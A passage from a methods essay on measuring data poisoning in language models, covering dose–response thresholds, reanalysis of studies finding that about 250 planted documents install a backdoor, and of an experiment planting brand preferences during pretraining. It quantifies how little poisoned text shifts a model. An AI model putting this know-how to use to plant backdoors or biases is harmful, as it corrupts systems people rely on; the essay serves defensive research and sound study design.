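and the minimum is at θ = ε. The planted text therefore moves the model by an amount proportional to the dose, while the clean loss rises by ε²/2. Doubling the dose quadruples the damage, because the clean loss is flat at its lowest point. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for models with many parameters, provided that the losses are smooth and the clean model is at a well-defined minimum.

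Ordinary training, however, doesn't minimise or maximise a model's preference score for Citroën, so there is no reason to expect the score to be flat at the clean model. By the same reasoning, the shift should be roughly proportional to dose near zero, so the linear curve is a sensible default for small doses.

Real training also stops before the model reaches a minimum, which adds a linear term to the damage. A sum of linear and quadratic terms can look like a power law with a fractional exponent over a limited range of doses. For example, 0.1ε + ε² has an average log-log slope of 1.49 between doses of 3% and 30%.

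Halder and colleagues include such terms in their theory but argue that the fractional exponent has another source. They propose that the model learns some directions in its parameter space extremely slowly, so training time limits how much clean signal and how much poison it absorbs. They derive a fractional exponent by letting the length of training change with the dose, but the published curves compare doses at the same length of training. When that length is fixed, their formula contains only ε and ε², so if both terms are positive, the exponent must lie between 1 and 2. The formula can't explain why the exponent in the smaller models starts near 1 and falls as training continues.

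Seed noise could produce some of these patterns. In the studies of small models described earlier, the standard deviation of loss across repeated runs was roughly 0.004 to 0.008, and an error of 0.005 in the clean model's loss shifts every Δ by about as much. If the true exponent is 1 and Δ rises from 0.02 to 0.2 over a tenfold range of doses, the fitted exponent is 0.91 when the clean loss is 0.005 too low and 1.11 when it is 0.005 too high. If the true exponent is 2 and Δ rises from 0.002 to 0.2 over the same range, a clean loss that is 0.005 too low reduces the fitted exponent to 1.47.

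A constant error can make the fitted exponent drift during training. Suppose the true values of Δ at two doses are 0.01 and 0.1, and a shared error adds 0.005 to both. The fitted exponent is 0.85. If the true values later halve while the error stays the same, the fitted exponent falls to 0.74, although the true relationship is still linear. A smooth drift across checkpoints is therefore weak evidence of a real change when all the checkpoints come from the same runs.

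Noise can't, however, account for damage many times larger than the differences between seeds. It is also a poor explanation for the fitted exponent rising with model size at the planned end of training. If size made no difference, independent errors would have only a 1 in 24 chance of putting the four models in that order. Halder and colleagues also report that the power law was less stable at small doses in the smaller models. They attribute this to a change in the underlying law, but seed noise could also contribute, because it distorts small values of Δ most.

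Several clean runs for each model size, and repeated runs at the lowest doses, would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers could then fit both the power law and the sum of linear and quadratic terms directly to the losses, estimating the clean loss as part of each fit. If both fit equally well, the fractional exponent would be a convenient summary of the curve over the doses tested, and no special mechanism would be needed to explain it.

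## Estimating a threshold dose

Readers of a dose–response curve often want a single number for how much planted text it takes to change the model. People call that number a threshold, but the word has several meanings, and estimates from the same experiment can differ more than a hundredfold depending on the definition.

### What "threshold" can mean

In the strictest sense, a threshold is a discontinuity, a dose below which planted text has no effect. None of the curves in the previous section has one, including the power law that Halder and colleagues fitted. Experiments can't prove that a discontinuity exists, because a smooth but very steep curve could produce the same results at any set of tested doses.

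Here, a threshold dose is the lowest dose at which the outcome reaches a level fixed in advance, such as a shift of 5 points. Smooth curves have threshold doses too, but the dose depends on the level chosen. If the shift is proportional to dose, a 5-point shift takes five times as much planted text as a 1-point shift. If the shift grows with the square root of the dose, a 5-point shift takes 25 times as much.

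Researchers may instead report the lowest dose with a statistically significant effect. That dose depends on the size of the experiment as well as on the model.

Hu and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model at each dose of a backdoor and tested each model on about 1,000 prompts after post-training. The planted behaviour appeared on 20.0% of prompts at a dose of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Clean models never showed it, so even 1.4%, or about 14 prompts, is clearly detectable. The lowest detectable dose is therefore 0.0005% or less, while the dose that makes the backdoor work on half of prompts is probably above 0.1%, which would be at least 200 times higher. The behaviour was more frequent at the lowest dose than at the middle one, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise from using a single seed. The choice of prompts could also explain this, since the difference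 is only about six prompts.

### Larger studies find lower thresholds

Suppose planted text shifts a preference score by 1, 2, 4 and 8 points at four doses, each ten times the last. One team estimates every shift with a standard error of 2.0 points, and another with 0.7 points. If the between-run standard deviation is 3 points, the first team needs about five runs per arm and the second needs 37. A shift counts as significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero.

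| Dose | True shift | Chance of significance, standard error 2.0 | Chance of significance, standard error 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 point | 7% | 30% |
| 0.001% | 2 points | 17% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 4 points | 52% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 8 points | 98% | over 99% |

If reliable detection requires at least 80% power, the smaller study can detect an effect only at a dose of 0.1%, while the larger one can at 0.001%. The apparent threshold is a hundred times lower in the larger study, even though the models in both respond to planted text in the same way.

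The result of any one small study is also hard to predict. If the errors at the four doses are independent, the lowest significant dose will be 0.0001% in 7% of such studies, 0.001% in 16%, 0.01% in 40% and 0.1% in 37%. Two teams could run the same experiment, analyze it correctly and publish thresholds that differ by a factor of 100.

### Why the first crossing comes too early

A threshold defined by a fixed level of shift, rather than by a significance test, doesn't depend directly on sample size. But a team can still misplace the threshold by choosing the first dose whose measured shift crosses that level, because each additional dose tested below the true threshold increases the chance that noise will push an estimate above the level.

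Suppose the level is 5 points, the true shift rises by 1 point from each dose to the next and reaches 5 at the fifth dose, and every estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The first estimate to reach 5 points will come from a dose below the true threshold 47% of the time and from one above it 27% of the time. If the team halves the spacing between doses, the first crossing comes too early 79% of the time, so testing more closely spaced doses makes this method worse. A fitted curve is less prone to this error because it uses the runs at every dose to locate the crossing.

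The same bias affects a threshold read from checkpoints during training. If a team saves a checkpoint every few hundred steps and reports the first one above the cutoff, each additional checkpoint raises the chance that noise alone produces a crossing.

### The benchmark dose in toxicology

Toxicologists had a similar problem with the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which a study finds no evidence of harm. The next dose up, where the harm is significant, is the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level. For decades, regulators used the NOAEL as the starting point for setting safe limits on food additives and pesticides.

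In *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) explain that studies with low power tend to produce higher no-observed-adverse-effect levels (NOAELs). A company that tests fewer animals is therefore more likely to conclude that a high dose is safe. If no dose has a significant effect, the NOAEL is the highest dose tested. The size of the effect at the NOAEL is also unknown, though it averages about 10% across studies for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether an animal develops a tumour.

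Researchers can make the same mistake when they describe a poisoning dose as having no effect. If the measured shift at that dose is 1.5 points with a standard error of 2, the 95% confidence interval extends up to 5.4 points.

Since 2009 the authority has preferred a different method, the benchmark dose. Toxicologists first choose a benchmark response, which is a small change, relative to unexposed animals, that would matter for health. They then fit curves to the data from all doses and estimate the dose that produces that change. An interval around the estimate shows its uncertainty, and regulators normally use the lower limit. A small study widens the interval and lowers that limit, so poor data no longer make a substance look safer.

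The benchmark dose is a threshold dose with an interval attached, so a poisoning study can use it with few changes. The main one concerns repeated measurements. Animals from the same litter resemble each other, and More and colleagues warn that ignoring this makes intervals too narrow. Prompts put to the same run are like animals from the same litter. The procedure for planted text could be:

1. Choose the benchmark shift before seeing any results, for example 5 points above the clean score. It should lie within the range of shifts that the doses are likely to produce, so that the curve doesn't have to extrapolate.
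2. Train clean runs and runs at three or more doses, and average each run's answers into one score. The default curves for continuous outcomes have four parameters, so they need at least four doses including zero.
3. Check whether the doses can locate the benchmark. If even the lowest dose has the full effect, the data show little more than that the threshold is lower still.
4. Fit several curves to the run scores and average them, giving more weight to those that fit better. Find the dose at which the averaged curve is 5 points above its own clean level.
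5. Draw whole runs with replacement, separately among the clean controls and at each dose, and repeat step 4 with the selected runs. Do this at least 1,000 times.
6. Sort the resulting doses. The 5th and 95th percentiles are the limits of a 90% interval. If a curve never reaches the benchmark, count its threshold as above the highest dose, because discarding it would make the interval too short.
7. Report the estimate and both limits, along with the curves and their weights.

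Resampling only three runs per dose with replacement makes the standard error of each dose's average about 18% too small. Multiplying each run's deviation from that average by √(3/2) before resampling corrects this, but three runs still give few distinct combinations.

The 2022 guidance recommends Bayesian intervals instead of resampling. Bayesian intervals combine the data with earlier knowledge, such as the scores of clean controls in previous studies, and give the probability that the benchmark dose lies in a given range. When More and colleagues reanalysed two older datasets, the two approaches gave similar intervals. Resampling is simpler to adapt to runs and prompts.

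A developer who wants to know how little planted text might cause a 5-point shift needs the lower limit, while someone who claims that a certain dose is enough to cause that shift needs the upper limit.

The interval can be wide even for a fairly large study. The earlier 22-run design, for example, has doses from 0.001% to 0.1% and a standard deviation of 3 points. Suppose the true shift is 5 points at 0.01% and changes by 4 points with every tenfold change in dose. Even if the team knows the standard deviation and the shape of the curve, a typical 90% interval for the 5-point threshold runs from about 0.0023% to 0.043%. Quadrupling the number of runs to 88 would narrow it to between 0.005% and 0.02%.

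More and colleagues recommend considering alternatives to the lower limit when the upper limit is more than 50 times the lower one, when the estimate is more than 20 times the lower limit, or when the estimate is less than a tenth of the lowest dose tested. They describe these cutoffs as plausible but untested. In the 22-run example, the upper limit is only about 18 times the lower one, so a study can pass the 50-fold test without locating the threshold precisely.

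### What 100 and 250 documents show

The best-known threshold in poisoning research comes from Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in each of eight combinations of model and corpus. All four model sizes were trained on a standard corpus, and the two smallest were also trained on half-sized and double-sized ones. Training each of the resulting 24 configurations with three seeds produced 72 models.

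The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, because the text had visibly deteriorated by then. Their charts show the average of the three runs, with shading from the lowest to the highest. The shading is easy to mistake for a confidence interval, but a fourth run from the same distribution would fall outside it half the time.

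With 250 or 500 documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack never succeeded. Raising the cutoff for success from 50 to 100 or 150 would therefore give the same conclusion.

Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts of how the effect changed as models were trained on more of the planted documents. The last column of the table gives approximate values read from those charts.

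| Parameters | Training tokens (billions) | Runs at each dose | Planted documents seen when the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 and 24 | 9 | 150–250 |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 and 80 | 9 | 100–200 |
| 7 billion | 140 | 3 | 100–125 |
| 13 billion | 260 | 3 | 100–125 |

These results rule out the possibility that the number of poisoned documents needed is proportional to corpus size. The largest corpus had 43 times as many tokens as the smallest model's half-sized corpus, where 100 poisoned documents were not enough. A proportional rule would therefore require more than 4,300 in the largest corpus, but 250 were enough.

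The larger models were trained on larger corpora, and larger models may learn from fewer examples. The 600-million-parameter model allows a cleaner comparison because its corpus size varied while its model size stayed fixed. Since 100 documents failed in its half-sized corpus, a proportional rule would require more than 400 in its double-sized one, but 250 were again enough. This comparison covers only a fourfold range of corpus sizes, however, so the constant requirement across the full range could partly reflect the effects of dilution and model size cancelling out.

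The final scores don't show that the requirement is exactly constant. No model received a dose between 100 and 250 documents, so one configuration might have needed 101 and another 250. The results therefore also fit a requirement that rises by up to 2.5 times over a 43-fold increase in corpus size. If it followed a power law, its exponent could be as high as 0.24. At that exponent, a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens, the size used for Olmo 3 7B, would require about twice as many documents as one of 260 billion. If the requirement grew in proportion to corpus size, the larger corpus would require about 23 times as many.

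Measurements made during training narrow this gap. The effect appeared after fewer planted documents in the two largest models than in the smallest, so the number required probably didn't rise with model size. For a given model, the effect also appeared after similar numbers of planted documents in the 250-document and 500-document runs, even though the 250-document runs had by then processed about twice as much clean text.

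The number of poisoned documents a model has seen when an effect appears can still differ from the number needed in a complete run. A model that will receive 500 has seen about 125 after a quarter of its training, whereas a model that will receive only 100 sees the last of them near the end, when developers have usually lowered the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights). In separate fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Souly and colleagues found that lowering the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The threshold therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the model.

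Those fine-tuning experiments also provide some evidence that the number of planted examples needed grows slowly with the size of the training data. The researchers' fitted formula implies that increasing the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by about 17%. They caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

### How firmly 100 documents failed

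All 24 runs with 100 documents failed. If every run had the same probability of success, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on that probability would be about 12%, since 0.88²⁴ is about 0.05. But the runs came from eight configurations with different models and corpora, so their probabilities of success may have differed.

Without that assumption, 12% is still a valid upper limit for the average success rate across the eight configurations, but not for any particular one. For the 13-billion-parameter model, three failures in three runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% by the same one-sided standard. If 100 documents worked half the time in that model and never in the others, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all 24 runs would fail.

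The effect appeared in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models after only 100 to 125 documents, so a dose of 125 might have succeeded in these models and failed in the smallest. Runs with 125, 160 and 200 documents would cut the largest gap between neighbouring doses from 2.5-fold to less than 1.3-fold. Running these doses with ten seeds at the smallest and largest model sizes would test the claim that models of every size need the same number of documents much better than further runs at 500 would.

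### Why the number doesn't carry over to preferences

None of this gives a threshold for shifting a preference. Souly and colleagues list other behaviours as an open question, and Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors in code or bypass safety training than to produce gibberish.

Even among backdoors, the amount of planted text needed varies widely. At a dose of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models showed the planted behaviour on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. Their lowest dose, 2,500 documents, produced the behaviour on only 1.4% of prompts, although it was ten times the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. However, Hu and colleagues measured the behaviour after post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues measured gibberish before it.

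Post-training can change a threshold or remove the effect. Souly and colleagues planted another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Fine-tuning the model on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English then reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. Ordinary post-training wouldn't target a planted preference so directly, but it still removed most of the shift in Graf and colleagues' largest model.

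Ordinary text can also counteract a planted preference. A made-up trigger phrase appears almost nowhere except in the planted documents, so adding clean data gives the model hardly any evidence against the association. Citroën and Renault appear in ordinary text, so a larger corpus contains more mentions of them. The amount of planted text needed to shift a preference might therefore grow with the corpus, even if the amount needed for a backdoor doesn't. No published experiment has tested this by varying the number of planted documents and the corpus size separately.

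Graf and colleagues used the 250-document figure to estimate the cost of poisoning a model through web comments, although their own experiments measured preference shifts. Their simulated comments were so short that 250 of them would contain only about 12,500 tokens. The lowest dose they tested in their largest model was about 520,000 tokens, or more than 10,000 comments. Their experiments therefore don't show whether 250 comments would shift a preference. Finding out would require a benchmark shift for preferences and repeated runs at much lower doses.

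## Judging a published preference curve

The preference experiment by Graf and colleagues is a useful case because it produced both very large and very small shifts. The paper reports no repeated seeds or confidence intervals, so readers have to judge which of its conclusions noise could explain.

### The design and the scores

Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million (65M) to 1.3 billion (1.3B) parameters. Planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens, and each poisoned run promoted Citroën, Boeing or Pfizer over its rival. The researchers tested the models on 20 held-out prompts per brand pair, before and after supervised fine-tuning, and averaged the results over the three pairs. The table gives the models' clean scores in percent and their shifts in percentage points.

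| Size | Clean, before | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | Clean, after | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 55.3 | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | 56.5 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150M | 53.2 | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | 55.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260M | 53.3 | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | 54.8 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709M | 52.1 | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | 53.5 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | 52.5 | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | 51.3 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

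Some of the paper's shifts differ by 0.1 from those calculated from the rounded scores. The last one, for instance, is 2.6 in the paper, but subtracting the rounded scores gives 2.7.

The score is probably the average probability that a model gives to the promoted answers, although the paper describes it as how often the model prefers the promoted brand. A count over 60 prompts could only change in steps of 1.7 points, and 36 of the 40 published scores fall between those steps. The paper also calls the score a preference probability elsewhere. An average probability could rise from 51% to 54% without changing the model's first choice on any prompt.

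Comparing prewritten answers can also misrepresent how a model uses a belief. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of France." In direct comparisons, the models preferred the false capital 96–100% of the time. When the researchers used a fixed rule to turn each model's yes-or-no answers into a choice among eight cities, the false city came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements.

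### A plausible noise level

The published results allow a rough estimate of the noise. Graf and colleagues also tested two other formats for the planted text at a dose of 0.1%, so each model size has five shifts after fine-tuning, all measured from the same clean score. The two extra shifts were +2.8 and +0.1 at 709M, and +2.2 and −0.3 at 1.3B. If dose and format made no difference at these two sizes, the five shifts at each size would differ only because of noise in the poisoned scores. Their pooled standard deviation is 1.3 points, which overestimates the noise if dose or format did matter. With so few values, the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 2.4 points.

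The clean score is probably at least as noisy as each poisoned score, because it seems to come from one run, while each poisoned score averages three, one per brand pair. It is reasonable to assume a standard error of 1.4 points for each score, which makes the standard error of a shift √(1.4² + 1.4²), or about 2 points.

Other experiments make 2 points look plausible. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that random initial weights or data shuffling can change benchmark accuracy by 2–4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, though these figures are differences between runs, not standard deviations. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, three unmodified 3-billion-parameter models differed by up to 1.6 points on a test that compares pairs of sentences, as a preference test compares pairs of answers.

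Noise may be smaller before fine-tuning. At a dose of 0.1%, the fifteen shifts, one for each combination of five model sizes and three formats, all lie between 17.4 and 20.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Real differences between sizes and formats would normally add to that spread, so the noise is unlikely to be much larger than 0.9 points, at least at a dose where the effect has levelled off.

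### Planted text shifts base models

Noise cannot plausibly explain the shifts of about 19 to 21 points at the highest dose, which appeared at all five sizes. If the standard error is 2 points, as assumed, each shift is more than nine standard errors from zero. Even two single runs would rarely differ by that much unless the between-run standard deviation were nearly 7 points.

The smallest shifts are less certain. At a dose of 0.001%, the 65M model shifted by 3.0 points, or 1.5 standard errors, so that result alone could easily be chance. The two largest models shifted by 11 points at the same dose, which is unlikely to be chance.

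Besides noise, the order of the brand names could explain the curve. In all nine of the paper's printed example questions, the promoted brand comes first, as in "Pfizer or Moderna?" If the other questions follow this pattern, the models may have learned partly to choose whichever name comes first. Small models often have that tendency anyway, which might also explain why every clean score is above 50%. Testing the finished models with the names reversed would help check for this bias, but training more seeds wouldn't, because every run would have the same bias.

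### The effect rises with dose, up to a point

Before fine-tuning, the shift increases at every step in dose for all five sizes. If dose made no difference, the three poisoned scores at one size would fall in that order one time in six, and at all five sizes one time in 7,776. This comparison doesn't use the clean scores, so errors in them don't affect it.

The rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is doubtful in the largest model, though, where it is only 0.3 points, compared with 9.1 points at 65M. At any given share, the 1.3B model was also trained on 20 times as many planted tokens as the 65M model. The next table pairs models trained on similar numbers of planted tokens at shares that differ tenfold.

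| Planted tokens (millions) | Smaller model | Before | After | Larger model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26–0.28 | 65M, 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 | 709M, 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 0.52–0.60 | 150M, 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 | 1.3B, 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 2.6–2.8 | 65M, 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 | 709M, 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2–6.0 | 150M, 0.1% | +20.1 | +5.6 | 1.3B, 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |

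Before fine-tuning, the matched models differ by at most 1.6 points in three rows and by 4.8 points in the other, which is 1.7 standard errors under the 2-point assumption. The number of planted tokens therefore predicts the shift in base models much better than the share does, which fits what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. This pattern would also explain why the lowest share appears to work better in larger models. The evidence is indirect, because model size and the amount of clean text also differ within each row.

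After fine-tuning, the case for a dose effect is much weaker. The shift increases steadily across the three doses at only two of the five model sizes, 65M and 150M, and at least two sizes would show this pattern by chance about 20% of the time. Most of the evidence comes from the 65M model, where the shift grew by 5.6 points between the lowest and highest doses. The standard error of that difference is about 2 points, since the clean score cancels out.

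At 1.3B, the same hundredfold increase in dose raised the shift by 0.3 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −3.6 to 4.2. The data are consistent with a plateau, but also with a rise larger than the whole measured effect.

### Fifteen positive shifts out of fifteen

All fifteen fine-tuned shifts in the main table are positive. If the sign of each were an independent coin toss, all fifteen would be positive in one of every 32,768 experiments on average.

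The tosses aren't independent, because one unusually low clean score makes all three shifts at that size positive. If planted text had no effect and the four scores at one size were equally noisy, the clean score would be the lowest of the four a quarter of the time. The probability of this happening at all five sizes is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024.

That is still strong evidence that some effect survives fine-tuning in at least some of the models, but the evidence is much weaker for the largest ones. For 709M and 1.3B together, the probability of six positive shifts by chance is 1 in 16, compared with 1 in 64 if the six tests were independent. The three shifts at 1.3B average 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 5.9 points under the same noise assumption. The one negative shift among the extra formats was also at 1.3B.

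Tian and Rizoiu avoided this problem by training separate clean controls for each of their eight models. False choices increased in all eight, which would happen by chance only once in 256 experiments if the models' errors were independent.

### Fading with model size

After fine-tuning, the shift at a dose of 0.1% falls from 7.4 points in the smallest model to 2.6 in the largest. Using the poisoned scores alone would exaggerate this decline, because they fall by 9.9 points while the clean scores also fall by 5.2.

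A straight line fitted to the five shifts falls by 4.5 points for every tenfold increase in model size. If each shift has a standard error of 2 points, the slope has a standard error of 1.9 and the decline is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but with a standard error of 3 points per shift it is not (p = 0.12).

The three extra formats strengthen the case, since all of them show smaller shifts in the largest model than in the smallest. In the version without chat labels, the shift falls from 9.0 points to −0.3. When the formats are averaged at each size, the shift declines by 5.5 points per tenfold increase in model size. Even after allowing for the shared clean scores, this decline is 3.5 standard errors from zero under the 2-point assumption and 2.3 under the 3-point assumption.

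Matching the models by planted tokens gives a similar result. In all four rows of the second table, the smaller model kept a larger shift after fine-tuning. The difference averaged 3.5 points, or about two standard errors. So the remaining shift probably does shrink as models get larger, but we can't tell from the table at what size it stops shrinking. The increase from 0.9 points at 709M to 2.6 at 1.3B is well within the noise.

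### Under 15% retained

Graf and colleagues summarise the fade as retention, the shift after fine-tuning divided by the shift before it. At a dose of 0.1%, they report that retention drops from about 40% at 65M to under 15% at both 709M and 1.3B. For the largest model, retention is 2.6/19.0, or 14%.

An error of 2 points in the fine-tuned shift changes this result a great deal:

- If the true shift is 0.6 points, retention is 0.6/19.0, or about 3%.
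- If the true shift is 4.6 points, retention is 4.6/19.0, or about 24%.

These values are for an error of one standard error in either direction. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide, from −7% to 34%. The same error in the shift before fine-tuning would have little effect, leaving retention between 12% and 15%.

The 15% limit also depends on the dose. At 1.3B, retention is 18% at a dose of 0.01% and 21% at 0.001%. These figures don't differ reliably from 14%, but both are above 15%, so "under 15%" describes one column of the results rather than a general property of large models.

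More runs are unlikely to establish that retention is under 15% at 1.3B. That would require the true shift after fine-tuning to be under 2.85 points, only 0.25 above the estimate of 2.6. If the estimate stayed the same, showing this with 95% confidence would take more than 170 times as many runs. The claim that the 1.3B model retains much less than the 65M model is more useful, and a few additional runs could test it.

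### Which runs would settle the doubtful claims

The step that takes the least compute is to use each poisoned run as a control for the two pairs its planted text doesn't mention, since this requires no training. At 1.3B, the three doses and two extra formats provide ten such runs for each pair, besides the clean one. Scoring all of them on every pair would remove most of the error in the clean score, unless text about one pair also shifts the others. Also scoring them with the names reversed would show whether the models favor whichever name comes first.

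Outsiders may not be able to do this, because in late July 2026 the Hugging Face page for Graf and colleagues' paper linked to no models or datasets. The team could also report the three pairs separately, which would show whether one brand accounts for most of the average.

New pretraining runs take more compute, about 36 node-hours (nine hours on four nodes) for each 1.3B model. The next table gives the estimated compute needed to answer three questions about the 1.3B model after fine-tuning, using the assumed 2-point standard error and excluding the fine-tuning itself.

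| Question | New 1.3B runs | Node-hours | Time on four nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any shift remain? | 4 clean | 144 | 36 hours |
| Is the shift at 0.1% smaller than at 65M? | 3 clean, 9 poisoned | 432 | 4.5 days |
| Does a hundredfold change in dose move it by 2 points? | 48 poisoned | 1,728 | 18 days |

Four clean runs would give about 75% power if the true average shift is 2.7 points, because they would reduce an error that affects all three doses. The other two designs have about 80% power for differences of 4.8 and 2 points respectively. The comparison with the 65M model also needs 12 new runs at that size, which would add only about one node-hour in total if training time is proportional to parameters times tokens.

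By the same estimate, repeating every main-format run for the three smallest sizes would take about 20 node-hours, less than one run at 1.3B. The real figure may be higher because small models use chips less efficiently, but limited compute is still a poor reason to train only one seed at those sizes.

*ReScraper* (2026), a study of methods for cleaning web text, took this approach when comparing two training corpora. It trained with five seeds per corpus, but only for its smallest model (400 million parameters). Every score for one corpus was higher than every score for the other, so the difference was clearly real, though the single runs in the main results had overstated it by about 14%. For the poisoning experiment, repeated small runs could establish how dose affects small fine-tuned models, but they couldn't show how much of the shift remains at 1.3B parameters.

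Repeating only the end of a run also saves money. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model to 90% of its planned length, then completed the last 10% three times with different data. Scores on single tasks differed by up to 1.7 points, while the average over ten tasks had a standard deviation of 0.1. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each repeated ending would take about 3.6 node-hours but, like late checkpoints, would miss much of the difference between separate runs.

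The team should also repeat fine-tuning on the existing models, because fine-tuning adds its own noise. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy across five fine-tuning seeds had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on the least stable task and 0.3 on the most stable. Those tasks aren't preference tests, so the figures show only that the noise varies widely between outcomes.

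### A checklist for preference curves

General checklists may miss these problems. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found at least one of nine common pitfalls in every paper. The nine include sensitivity to prompts and unsupported generalisation from one model to another, but not variation between training runs.

Tian and Rizoiu set a better example for reporting. They give the mean and standard deviation over five seeds for both clean and poisoned models, so readers can check individual results. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate of false choices rose from 1.1 ± 0.6% to 2.8 ± 1.7%, and an unpaired t-test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.09. Poisoned runs varied more than clean ones in all eight models, so repeating only the clean runs could understate the noise. Tian and Rizoiu also measured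 how often two clean models with different seeds disagreed, and subtracted this from the disagreement between clean and poisoned models.

Anyone reading or reporting a preference curve can check the following points:

- How many separately trained models contribute to each score, and what differed between them? The main table here has no repeated seeds, and its averages hide the three brand pairs.
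- Does every shift include the uncertainty in the clean score? At 1.3B, all three fine-tuned shifts depend on a single figure of 51.3%.
- Is the score a count of choices or an average of probabilities? "How often the model prefers" suggests a count, but the published values don't fit one.
- Did the test put each brand first equally often? The promoted brand comes first in every example that the paper prints.
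- Does the paper give the dose in tokens as well as a share? A fixed share made the lowest dose look more effective in larger models, which had seen more planted text.
- Do ratios have intervals, and do they hold at other doses? "Under 15%" has neither an interval nor support from the two lower doses at 1.3B.
- Can other researchers test the models again? Without the checkpoints, they can't reverse the brand order or use the poisoned runs as controls for other pairs.
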